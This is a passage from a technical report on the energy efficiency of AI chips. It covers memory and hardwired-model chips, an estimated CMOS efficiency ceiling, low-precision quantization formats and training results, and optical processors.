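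*RPU* proposes a smaller change, a memory stack with far less capacity but the same bandwidth per millimetre of chip edge. Its shorter internal paths reduce the energy to 1.45 pJ per bit. The memory costs 1.81 times as much per gigabyte, but a system built for fast replies needs much less of it.

Designers can also keep all the data in SRAM, the memory made from transistors on the processor itself. This avoids fetching data from external memory, but SRAM takes up a lot of space. The chip makers Cerebras and Groq both tried this, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) notes that both later had to add external DRAM.

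Better placement of data on a general-purpose AI chip has produced smaller gains. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports tests of a chip that the company designed to minimise data movement. On three public models, the chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, which predate Rubin. The comparison uses each chip's rated power rather than the power it drew.

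### Building a model into the chip

A more radical way to avoid fetching weights is to make them part of the circuit. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has built a test chip, HC1, with the 8-billion-weight model Llama 3.1 8B fixed in its silicon. The chip has 53 billion transistors on 815 square millimetres and produces over 17,000 tokens per second for one user. Taalas lists the server's power as 2.5 kilowatts, so each token would take no more than 0.15 joules even if the server produced only that one stream. Reading the same weights from HBM at 6.9 pJ per bit would take 0.9 joules at 16 bits per weight, or 0.2 joules at 4 bits, not counting the arithmetic.

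At two operations per weight, HC1's 0.15 joules per token is about 10^11 operations per joule, roughly a hundredth of Rubin's peak. HC1's advantage is that it works well without hundreds of users.

The drawbacks are size and inflexibility. At HC1's density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips of the same size, and each chip runs only the model built into it. Sze told the National Academies workshop that designers often avoid hard-coding because models differ greatly in their weights and structure. Taalas says that a new model changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers and takes about two months, according to CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026). Its second chip is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reported the processor maker's acquisition of Taalas in August.

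Other designs exist only on paper or in simulation. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a chip that stores the weights in the pattern of its metal wiring. It projects 36 tokens per joule, 1,047 times as many as a GPU, from 13,232 square millimetres of silicon, with a design cost of $184 million. Exstill's design fixes the structure of the network but lets the owner load new weights, and keeps both the weights and the conversations on the chip. In simulation, it runs the unmodified Qwen model using 3.4 times the energy of the arithmetic alone, while the B300 uses several hundred times. If a manufactured chip comes close to this, most of the B300's excess energy use is due to its being general-purpose rather than to a physical limit.

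### The 2023 estimate of a ceiling

Ho and colleagues asked how efficient CMOS could become if designers optimised everything for energy. They add the two losses they expect to matter most:

energy per operation = N × Q + N × c × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch in one 4-bit operation, and the calculation assumes one wire per switch. Q is the energy lost per switch, c is the wire's capacitance per unit length, L is its average length, and V is the supply voltage. The table gives their ranges and geometric midpoints.

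| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch, Q | 3 × 10^-20 J | 1.7 × 10^-19 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per operation, N | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, c | 0.2 pF/cm | 0.63 pF/cm | 2 pF/cm |
| Average wire length, L | 12.5 nm | 49 nm | 190 nm |
| Supply voltage, V | 0.1 V | 0.24 V | 0.6 V |

The middle value for Q is almost exactly the 1 electronvolt that Frank gives as the reliability limit for switches that do not recover their energy. The upper end of N allows for control circuitry. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them are used for these operations, that is ten times the roughly 4,800 that a bare multiplier would need.

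Ho and colleagues estimate L by assuming that the average wire is about five times as long as the spacing between transistors. The upper value uses the spacing that the industry's roadmap gives for 2037, and the lower value is based on a transistor whose gate is a single silicon crystal cell wide.

The supply voltage cannot fall indefinitely because a transistor's "on" and "off" currents must be different enough to distinguish. At room temperature, an ideal transistor needs 60 millivolts to change its current tenfold. The theoretical minimum supply voltage is 36 millivolts, at which the "on" current would be only four times the "off" current. Very low voltages also slow circuits down, so they leak current for longer during each operation. One study of a multiplier found that total energy was lowest at around 0.2 volts.

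Considering switching alone, the ranges allow 3.3 × 10^14 to 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule. The wire figures need correcting. The inputs give:

- Worst case: 3,000 × (2 × 10^-10 F/m) × (1.9 × 10^-7 m) × (0.6 V)² = 4.1 × 10^-14 J, or 2.4 × 10^13 operations per joule.
- Best case: 30 × (2 × 10^-11 F/m) × (1.25 × 10^-8 m) × (0.1 V)² = 7.5 × 10^-20 J, or 1.3 × 10^19 operations per joule.

The paper gives a range of 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18. The upper figure is probably a slip, since the paper's discussion of leakage uses roughly 10^19. An error there need not affect the final estimate, because the researchers simulated it by drawing repeatedly from the input ranges rather than from these totals.

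The simulation gave a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The range within one standard deviation is about 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16. Putting the middle values into the formula gives 9 × 10^15, with switching and wires contributing almost equally to the energy loss. The simulated mean is lower partly because the larger of the two losses largely determines the result of each draw.

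*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS at around 0.1 pJ per operation, or 10^13 operations per joule. It cites Ho and colleagues, but their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 470 times higher, and Rubin already exceeds 10^13 operations per joule at 4-bit precision.

### What the ceiling assumes

The estimate covers digital chips that store information as electric charge, discard their signal energy, run near room temperature and keep memory separate from logic. A chip that differs in any of these ways could have a different limit.

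| Assumption | Effect of relaxing it |
|---|---|
| Irreversible switching | Circuits could recover part of both losses, at the cost of speed and extra circuitry |
| Near room temperature | Voltages could fall, but a refrigerator would need power |
| Memory separate from logic | Chips could avoid most long-distance fetching |
| Digital logic | Analogue circuits could multiply with fewer devices, but with noise |
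| Signals carried by charge | Light could carry data with little loss over distance |
| 4-bit numbers | Multiplication energy falls roughly with the square of the number of bits |

Cooling could help CMOS even though it cannot lower the Landauer bound for a computer in a warm room. Suppose a chip at 77 kelvin could run at a voltage 3.9 times lower, in proportion to its temperature. Its wires would lose 15 times less energy. Running an ideal refrigerator would bring total energy use to 3.9 times the chip's own, so the net saving would be about fourfold. With a refrigerator a third as efficient, the saving would be only 1.6-fold.

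The assumption about memory matters most for AI. Ho and colleagues base their wire lengths on those inside the arithmetic unit, so their ceiling excludes the energy of fetching data from DRAM. At 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, fetching one 4-bit weight from HBM4 would use the same energy as 120,000 operations, and fetching it from hybrid-bonded memory would use the same energy as 12,000 operations. A chip could approach the ceiling only if it reused each fetched number many thousands of times or stored its weights right next to the arithmetic units.

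### The present gap and how long it might last

NVIDIA's figure for a 100-megawatt Rubin facility is 1.4 × 10^21 dense 4-bit operations per second, or 1.4 × 10^13 per joule. This is about 1/340 of the central estimate, and the efficiency of the chip alone is about 1/310 of it. The facility figure depends on power-management software called MaxLPS, which NVIDIA says can fit up to 40% more chips into the same power budget, as Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA* reports. Without the 40% gain, the figure would be 10^13 operations per joule.

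The research group Epoch AI found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that the best AI chips had doubled their operations per joule about every two years. Its current overview, *AI energy use*, still estimates the improvement at roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips would close a 340-fold gap in about 17 years. Lowering or raising the ceiling by one standard deviation changes this to 12 or 22 years.

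There are good reasons to doubt that the trend will last that long. Dally told the workshop that the large gains of the past decade came from using fewer bits per number, not from smaller transistors, and that this method is largely "mined out". Progress at a fixed precision already looks slow. Rubin delivers 1.7 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule at its 2.3-kilowatt rating, only about a fifth more than the H100, which NVIDIA launched in 2022. That is less than the 2.1 × 10^12 that Epoch AI listed for Meta's MTIA chip in 2024. NVIDIA designed Rubin mainly for lower precision, so this comparison understates its progress on the work it will usually do.

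Wires are a harder problem, because Ho and colleagues assume much better wires in the middle of their ranges than chips have now. Today's values are about 2 picofarads per centimetre for capacitance, 240 nanometres for average length and 0.7 volts for supply voltage, so reaching the middle values would reduce the energy per wire about 130-fold. In the 2022 industry roadmap that they use, capacitance stays the same over 15 years, transistor spacing falls from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037, and the supply voltage falls to 0.6 volts. These changes would reduce the energy per wire only 1.7-fold.

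Circuit design offers more in the near term. Dally referred to technology that would deliver 100 trillion operations per second per watt, citing a 5-nanometre research accelerator from 2022 that reached 95.6 trillion with 4-bit numbers. That is about seven times Rubin's facility figure, though for a much smaller system. If designers reduced the number of switches per operation to 300 but wires improved only as the roadmap expects, the wires alone would limit chips to about 240 trillion operations per second per watt, or 17 times the Rubin facility figure. The 40% trend would reach that limit in eight or nine years.

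AI may speed up chip design. OpenAI says its models helped take Jalapeño from initial design to a finished layout in nine months and fit more arithmetic onto the chip. Faster design can bring simpler circuits and shorter data paths to market sooner. But closing the rest of the gap depends on lower voltages and lower-capacitance wires, which need new materials and manufacturing processes.

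## Using fewer bits: low-precision arithmetic and quantization

Neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic because each output is a sum of thousands of products, whose rounding errors partly cancel. Chip designers have therefore shortened the numbers from 32 bits in 2012 to as few as 4 today, which has improved performance far more than better transistors have. But shorter numbers can make a model worse, and each further cut saves less.

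### Why bits cost energy

A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication on paper. It combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, then adds up the results. The first step takes 64 AND gates for two 8-bit numbers and 256 for two 16-bit numbers. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the multiplier's circuitry, and roughly its energy, to a quarter. Moving a number takes energy in proportion to its number of bits, so halving the bits only halves the energy of fetching it from memory.

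*Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) lists energies for an older 45-nanometre process that fit both rules. Multiplying 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, 15.5 times as much as multiplying 8-bit ones and close to the 16 times predicted by the square rule. Adding 32-bit numbers takes only about 3.3 times as much energy as adding 8-bit ones, because an adder handles each bit position once.

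To multiply two floating-point numbers, a circuit multiplies their digits and adds their exponents, so digits require more circuitry than exponent bits. Google's bfloat16 format has 8 exponent bits and 7 digit bits, while standard FP16 has 5 and 10. Both formats also have an unwritten leading 1, so their multipliers handle 8 and 11 digits. If a multiplier's area grows with the square of the number of digits, the ratio is 64 to 121, which is consistent with Wang and Kanwar's statement in *BFloat16* (2019) that a bfloat16 multiplier takes up about half as much silicon as an FP16 one. They also say that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the number of digits.

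### The gain on one chip

According to NVIDIA's dense figures, Rubin is 8.75 times faster at 4 bits than at 16, compared with 4 times under the linear rule and 16 times under the square rule. If the chip draws the same power at each precision, its operations per joule also rise by a factor of 8.75.

Going from 16 bits to 8 makes Rubin 4.4 times faster, but going from 8 to 4 only doubles its speed. One reason to expect smaller gains at low precision is that the running sum still needs many bits when the factors have few. In Dally's 45-nanometre figures, an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and adding the product to a 32-bit sum takes 0.1. With 4-bit factors, the square rule cuts the multiplication to a quarter, or 0.05 picojoules, but the addition still takes 0.1, so the total only halves, from 0.3 to 0.15.

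The ratios also depend on how much circuitry designers give each format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an NVIDIA report, puts 4-bit arithmetic at four times the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on the GB200 chip and six times on the closely related GB300. Comparisons between formats can also mislead in other ways. Epoch AI notes that the H100 is 59 times faster with 8-bit whole numbers than with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which is more than the square rule implies. About half of that factor comes from using a sparse speed for the 8-bit numbers, and much of the rest comes from specialised matrix circuits that the 32-bit figure leaves out.

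### Sixteen-bit efficiency since 2022

Comparing chips at a fixed precision separates the effect of shorter numbers from other improvements. The H100 chip performs 1.4 × 10^12 dense 16-bit operations per joule, half the number implied by NVIDIA's advertised sparse speed. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt Rubin facility performs 1.6 × 10^20 dense 16-bit operations per second, or 1.6 × 10^12 per joule.

The two figures are almost equal, but the second includes the power used by cooling, networking and host processors. An H100 server with eight chips draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, which lowers the H100's figure to 0.78 × 10^12. In a building with a PUE of 1.3, it would be 0.6 × 10^12, so the Rubin facility is about 2.7 times as efficient. This probably overstates the improvement, because the facility figure is calculated with every Rubin chip running at peak speed. With Supermicro's larger power allowance,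 the Rubin facility is only about 1.5 times as efficient.

Comparing the chips alone avoids these complications. The table uses dense speeds and 2.3 kilowatts for Rubin.

| Precision | H100, operations per joule | Rubin, operations per joule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1.7 × 10^12 | 1.2 × |
| 8 bits | 2.8 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 2.7 × |
| 4 bits | Not offered | 15.2 × 10^12 | 5.4 × (over the H100 at 8 bits) |

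Before the launch, *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* (Tom's Hardware) reported a power of 1.8 kilowatts, which would make the 16-bit gain 1.6-fold. Moving from 16-bit work on an H100 to 4-bit work on a Rubin gives about 11 times as many operations per joule, and a factor of 8.75 of that comes from the shorter numbers. The 8-bit row shows that NVIDIA also improved efficiency at a fixed precision by more than the 16-bit row suggests.

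Dally describes the same pattern over a longer period in a talk recorded in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). He says the performance of a single NVIDIA GPU rose 5,000-fold in 12 years. He attributes a factor of 32 to shorter numbers and only a factor of 3 to better manufacturing. Most of the rest came from instructions that start many multiplications at once, from skipping zeros, and from putting two pieces of silicon in one package.

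### Rounding a row of numbers

NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Quantization fits a network's numbers onto this short list in four steps:

1. Find the largest number in the row, ignoring signs, and divide it by 6 to get a scale.
2. Divide every number by the scale.
3. Round each result to the nearest value on the list and store its 4-bit code.
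4. To recover the numbers, multiply the stored values by the scale.

In the row below, the largest number is 0.60, so the scale is 0.1.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.12 | −0.31 | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Divided by 0.1 | 1.2 | −3.1 | 0.7 | 6 |
| Rounded and stored | 1 | −3 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Recovered | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Recovered if the row also contains 6.0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

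In the last line, adding one outlier, 6.0, raises the scale to 1 and turns two of the four original numbers into zero.

The main remedy is to give each small block of numbers its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the numbers in its block. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, each with an 8-bit scale, so a "4-bit" number takes up 4.5 bits. A 32-bit scale for the whole array keeps the block scales within range. A competing format, MXFP4, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. In the example, the scale would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.125, and 0.60 would be rounded to 0.50.

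The small difference between MXFP4 and NVFP4 matters in training. In NVIDIA's test with a model of 8 billion weights, the MXFP4 version needed 36% more training text, and so over a third more computation, to match the NVFP4 version. MXFP4 uses 4.25 bits per number, which takes about 6% less memory than NVFP4.

Designers can also deal with outliers by clipping them or by mixing numbers before rounding. Clipping treats every number beyond some limit as if it were at the limit. This distorts a few large numbers but leaves finer steps for all the others. Dally says that with the best choice of limit, 4 bits are almost as accurate as 6. To mix two numbers a and b, a circuit can replace them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which turns 6 and 0 into about 4.2 each. If it mixes both lists of factors in the same way, the sum of their products stays the same. NVIDIA's training method mixes 16 numbers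 at a time.

### Finished models and low-precision training

Developers can quantize a model after training it, which takes little time or computation, but the model learned its weights at high precision and cannot adapt to the rounding. If developers instead use low precision during training, the model adjusts to the rounded values and the training itself takes less energy.

Training is harder at low precision because it depends on gradients, the small corrections that determine which way each weight moves. Always rounding to the nearest value may turn many of these corrections into zero or push them repeatedly in the same direction. Stochastic rounding avoids this by choosing at random between the two nearest values. It rounds 1.2 to 1 with 60% probability and to 1.5 with 40% probability, so the average is still 1.2. The training program also keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, where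 small corrections can accumulate.

NVIDIA tested this method by training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text, and trained the same model at 8 bits for comparison. The 4-bit model's loss, the usual measure of prediction error in training, was less than 1% higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58%, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model. It was slightly better on mathematics (86.9% against 86.2%) but worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%). NVIDIA suspects that noise in the test explains the programming result. With only one run at each precision, a small real decline in some skills remains possible.

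Linear layers do most of the model's multiplying. NVIDIA kept 16% of them at 16 bits because training failed when all of them used 4 bits. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) confirmed the problem with an improved method. An 8-billion-weight model became unstable after 300 billion tokens when all its linear layers were 4-bit. With the last 15% of the network at 16 bits, the model completed a trillion tokens, and its loss was less than 1.2% worse than a fully 16-bit model's. For a 30-billion-weight model, the gap was less than 0.81%. The ranking of the methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker methods often looked better at first, so short experiments are poor evidence that a low-precision method will work at full scale.

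The exceptions use up much of the saving. Suppose Rubin does 84% of a model's multiplications at 4 bits and 16% at 16 bits. Its average speed at peak rates is:

1 ÷ (0.84/35 + 0.16/4) = 15.6

in units of 10^15 FLOP/s. This is slower than doing everything at 8 bits, which would reach 17.5. Most of the time goes to the few multiplications that remain at 16 bits. With those layers at 8 bits instead, which NVIDIA's report also recommends as an option, the average rises to 30. NVIDIA found too that training stayed stable with fewer high-precision layers than it had used. The benefit of 4-bit training on new chips therefore depends heavily on how developers treat the last tenth or so of the network.

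### Trading bits for size

Lower precision can save energy even if it slightly reduces a model's quality, because developers can make up for the loss with a larger model or more training. On Rubin, 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic, so it saves energy if reaching the same quality takes less than twice as many operations.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, made this trade-off more exact. They modelled low-precision training as a reduction in the network's effective number of weights, and suggested that a larger model at lower precision may be the best use of a fixed amount of computation. For models quantized after training, they found that the harm grows with the amount of training data, until extra training makes the quantized model worse. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) describes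 a similar finding by other researchers, that large or undertrained models withstand quantization better than fully trained ones. A likely reason is that longer training packs more information into each weight, so rounding destroys more of it. Good results from quantizing a lightly trained model may therefore not carry over to the small, heavily trained models that would suit a portable device.

*Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) found that the earlier formula fitted low-precision floating-point results poorly, and derived a new one that treats exponent bits, digit bits and block size separately. Like the earlier formula, the new one predicts that beyond a certain amount of training data, more data makes a low-precision model worse. Larger models, more bits and smaller blocks all raise this limit. NVIDIA's 12-billion-weight model stayed close to its 8-bit counterpart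 through about 830 tokens per weight, so for a mostly 4-bit model the limit may be too high to matter much. The new formula also implies that the best precision rises with the computing budget, which would be a reason not to keep reducing the number of bits in the largest training runs.

### Longer answers from quantized models

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and quantizing them to few bits can make them write more. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found this in models of 4 to 30 billion weights that were quantized after training. The extra steps often repeated or rechecked earlier ones. The added tokens can cancel the energy saved on each token. Cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4.5 reduces the energy of fetching them 3.6-fold, so the output would have to be 3.6 times as long to use up that saving. If the weights started at 8 bits, output 1.8 times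 as long would be enough.

Some of this waste is easy to remove. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that in up to 52% of quantized models' failures, the model had reached the right answer partway through but did not give it as the final answer. The researchers then made the models less likely to use words such as "but" and "wait", which tend to start a new line of reasoning. In tests across five models, three quantization methods and five benchmarks, this shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% while preserving or improving accuracy.

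Quantizing a model's working memory can do more harm than quantizing its weights. Some models keep a running summary of the text, called a recurrent state, and update it with every token, so rounding errors can build up over a long answer. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that when a Kimi model stored this state uniformly in 4 bits, it averaged about 63,000 tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics competition, close to the 65,536 limit, and got almost none right. A more selective quantization method kept answers close to their normal length and preserved accuracy. A 4-bit model can therefore do well on short tests and still fail at long tasks, depending on which of its numbers are quantized.

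### How much a weight can store

A weight stored in b bits cannot hold more than b bits of information. Most trained networks hold much less than their 16-bit weights could, which is why quantization works. Researchers can estimate how much a network holds by training it on random data, which it can only memorise, and counting how many bits it can reproduce.

Suppose such a test gave 2 bits per weight for a network with 10^10 weights. The network would hold 2 × 10^10 bits, which could not all fit in 10^10 1-bit weights but could fit in twice as many. The limit therefore applies to the total memory, not the number of bits per weight. The total could be 8 times smaller than with 16-bit weights, or 2.25 times smaller than with NVFP4.

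This limit applies only to a model that has to keep everything it has learned. Much of what a language model memorises may be irrelevant to a given job, and the model can look up facts in storage that uses fewer resources instead of keeping them in its weights. A model with enough capacity to hold the information may also fail to learn it during training.

### What is left below four bits

The most developed approach to using even fewer bits is the ternary network, in which every weight is −1, 0 or +1. Microsoft's BitNet models are the best-known example. Three equally likely values take log2 3, or about 1.58, bits per weight. The chip doesn't have to multiply activations by weights, because it can add, subtract or skip each activation instead.

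Removing the multiplication from a 4-bit multiply-accumulate saves only part of the energy, because the addition remains. On Dally's 45-nanometre figures, the operation takes about 0.15 picojoules with a 32-bit sum, and the multiplication accounts for only 0.05 of that, so removing it saves a third. With a 16-bit sum, each addition takes 0.05 picojoules, so removing the multiplication saves half. Further savings would have to come from sums with fewer bits or from fewer additions.

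The saving in memory traffic is larger. At about 6.5 picojoules per bit, roughly the HBM4 figure, a model with 10^10 weights serving one user would need this much energy per token:

| Weight format | Bits per weight | Energy to fetch all weights |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 1.04 J |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 0.29 J |
| Ternary, scales not counted | 1.58 | 0.10 J |

Going from 16 bits to NVFP4 saves 0.75 joules per token, and going from NVFP4 to ternary weights saves at most another 0.19. The ternary model would save less than that if it needed more weights to match the NVFP4 model's quality.

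Weights can take up even less space than this if some values are much more common. If nine in ten ternary weights are 0, and the rest are equally split between −1 and +1, an ideal code needs only 0.57 bits per weight, though decoding them takes energy. Dally mentions such coding as a way to get below one bit. Another option is to store the logarithm of each number, which turns multiplication into addition. In Dally's comparison of 4-bit formats, the largest rounding error is 9% for logarithms, 13% for floating-point numbers and 33% for whole numbers. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder, but a chip can postpone most of the conversion back to ordinary numbers until the end of a long sum.

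Dally says that going below 4 bits will be harder than the earlier steps, but he still sees "room for a bunch of doublings", which is more hopeful than his earlier remark that the method was largely exhausted. The figures above support one or two doublings. Going from 4 bits to 2 would save a factor of two under the linear rule and four under the square rule, so it would raise the estimated ceiling for CMOS, which assumes 4-bit numbers, by at most fourfold. The long sums and the extra weights make the likely gain closer to twofold. A threefold gain from shorter numbers would keep chips improving by 40% a year for a little over three years.

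## Optical processors and how to read their efficiency claims

Shorter numbers offer perhaps one or two more doublings in efficiency, but a machine might also save energy by multiplying with light instead of transistors. Optical processors are analogue, meaning they represent numbers as continuously varying quantities, such as the brightness of a beam. Analogue hardware is imprecise, but neural networks tolerate that. Most of their work is multiplying a list of inputs by a large matrix (a grid) of weights, which light does well. Published efficiency figures range from worse than an ordinary AI chip to a hundred times better. The worst figures tend to be measurements of whole processors, while the best are projections or count only the light.

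### How light multiplies

If a pixel emits light of brightness x and a mask lets through a fraction w of it, the transmitted light has brightness wx. A lens can focus the light from many such pixels onto one detector, which adds the products. With inputs of 0.5 and 0.8 and mask values of 0.4 and 0.5, the detector receives 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. Brightness can't be negative, so the machine handles negative numbers by adding an offset or by calculating the positive and negative parts separately.

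Optical chips often use interferometers instead of a mask. An interferometer splits a beam in two, slightly delays one half and recombines the halves. The delay determines how much light leaves through each of two exits, which sets a weight. A mesh of interferometers can multiply a list of inputs by a matrix.

Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication*, proposed encoding the weights as light too, so that they could change as quickly as the inputs. A detector responds to the square of a light wave's amplitude. If waves of amplitude x and w overlap in step on one detector and out of step on another, the difference between the two readings is proportional to:

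(x + w)² − (x − w)² = 4xw

Light passing through a mask or mesh needs no further energy to do the multiplying. The machine spends energy mainly at the edges, where it turns each input into light and each sum back into a digital number. A matrix with N inputs and N outputs performs N² multiply-accumulates but needs only N conversions in each direction, so:

energy per multiply-accumulate = (E_in + E_out)/N

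If each conversion takes 1 picojoule, the formula gives 0.02 picojoules for N = 100 and 0.002 for N = 1,000. It assumes that the weights are already in place. In Hamerly and colleagues' design, each weight is a new pulse of light, which has to be shared across many sets of inputs to keep energy use low.

### Photon noise

Photons arrive at random moments, so a detector that receives n photons on average will typically count about √n more or fewer. This is a relative error of 1/√n, or 10% for 100 photons and 1% for 10,000. When a detector adds many products together, the error applies to their sum. A sum of 1,000 products can therefore be measured with 1,000 photons, one per multiplication, with an error of about 3%. Each additional bit of precision halves the permitted error and so requires four times as many photons.

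Hamerly and colleagues used simulations to find how few photons a network could use before its error rate rose noticeably. For recognising handwritten digits, a network with inner layers of 100 units needed 5 to 10 photons per multiply-accumulate, while one with layers of 1,000 needed only 0.5 to 1 photons, or (0.5 to 1) × 10^-19 joules. AlexNet, an older network that classifies photographs, needed about 20 photons per multiply-accumulate.

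They point out that these energies can be below the Landauer minimum for a digital multiplier, which they put at 3 × 10^-18 joules for 1,000 gates. This is consistent with Landauer's principle, because overlapping light waves is reversible and erases nothing. But their digital figure is for 32-bit numbers, and the optical sums are far less precise. A 4-bit multiplication with 30 to 3,000 erasures has a minimum of 0.9 × 10^-19 to 9 × 10^-18 joules, so at similar precision the optical advantage could be small or absent.

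Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication*, tested the theory with a phone screen as the light source and a liquid-crystal mask. They aligned 505,521 screen pixels with the same number of mask pixels, then multiplied pairs of images pixel by pixel and summed the products. At 0.001 photons per multiplication, about 500 photons reached the detector for each sum, yet the error was about 6%.

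Wang and colleagues also ran a small network on the handwritten-digit test MNIST. With 3.1 detected photons per multiplication, it classified about 99% of the digits correctly, matching its accuracy on a digital computer. With 0.66 photons (2.5 × 10^-19 joules) per multiplication, it classified about 90% correctly. They tested 130 images, so the 90% figure has a standard error of nearly three percentage points. A digital computer performed the steps between layers, which took about 620 operations per image, compared with 89,400 optical multiplications.

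Training can reduce the number of photons further. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2025) describes a network whose training took into account that a single photon may activate a unit. The network reached 98% accuracy on the same test with 0.038 photons per multiply-accumulate. The minimum number of photons set by photon noise therefore depends on the network, the task and the required accuracy.

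### Counting the whole machine

The photon counts include only light that reached the detector. Wang and colleagues dimmed the phone's light with filters to get below one photon, and the figures leave out the phone, the mask and the detector's electronics. They also estimated the total for a future machine with a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 4- or 5-bit numbers that accepts a billion sets of inputs per second:

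| Part of the machine | Energy per multiply-accumulate, in 10^-18 J |
|---|---|
| Producing and detecting light | 100 |
| Wires | 100 |
| Holding the weights on the mask | 63 |
| Memory for inputs and outputs | 50 |
| Converting sums to digital form | 10 |
| Converting and modulating inputs | 6 |
| Total | About 330 |

The total is more than a thousand times the light energy detected in the experiment. The researchers round it up to about 10^-15 joules, which would still be 1/130 of what NVIDIA's Rubin chip uses for a 4-bit multiply-accumulate. However, the estimate assumes memory that uses 0.1 picojoules for each 4-bit number. Ordinary off-chip memory, at the 4 picojoules they give, would alone add 2 × 10^-15 joules. The weights must also stay on the mask for a long time, because commercial liquid-crystal displays change at most a few hundred times a second.

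Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, made a less favourable estimate based on existing components. At a billion samples per second, converting an 8-bit input to analogue form takes about 4 picojoules, converting an output back takes another 4, and the amplifier between the light detector and the converter takes 30. The total is 38 picojoules per line, or 0.29 per multiply-accumulate in a matrix 128 wide. Rubin uses 0.26 picojoules for an 8-bit multiply-accumulate, including its memory.

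A wider matrix spreads these overheads over more multiplications, but it also loses more light. In the interferometer mesh that the researchers modelled, a beam crosses up to N + 1 splitters, and each absorbs or scatters about 5% of it. After 129 splitters the beam is about 900 times weaker, so the laser must emit more power to compensate. The researchers conclude that meshes could reach at most about 10^13 operations per joule, while chips that weight the light with tiny ring-shaped waveguides could reach about 1.5 × 10^13. A third design, which splits every input evenly among all the outputs, could reach only 4 × 10^11.

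### Lightmatter's processor

Lightmatter built one of the few optical processors large enough to run standard neural networks. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. Counting both, that is 8.2 × 10^11 operations per joule. The efficiency is lower if the 78 watts exclude the laser's electricity supply. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues cite lasers that turn 9% to 35% of their electricity into light, so producing 1.6 watts of light would take 5 to 18 watts of electricity.

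NVIDIA's H100 performs 1.7 times as many dense 16-bit operations per joule as Lightmatter's optical processor, even though the H100 was three years old when the optical processor appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Newer GPUs have a larger advantage. Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025), in *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*, put the leading GPUs of that year at 4.5 × 10^12 dense 8-bit operations per joule. If those GPUs, like the H100, perform half as many at 16 bits, they are 2.7 times as efficient as the optical processor.

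Calling Lightmatter's format 16-bit may overstate its precision, because each block of numbers shares a scale, much as in NVFP4, and the analogue stage works on fixed-point numbers of limited precision. Even so, *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that an image-recognition network kept 97.8% of its 32-bit accuracy without retraining.

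The processor is also only partly optical. Light distributes the inputs, but electronic circuits apply the weights and add the products. Dedicated circuits also have to stabilise each of about a million temperature-sensitive optical components. The processor's four 128 × 128 matrices reach 65.5 trillion operations per second at about 500 million cycles per second, which is slower than an ordinary processor's clock. The light accounts for only 2% of the power, but that still provides about 380,000 infrared photons per multiply-accumulate, far too many for photon noise to be the limit on this machine.

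### Other machines and five questions

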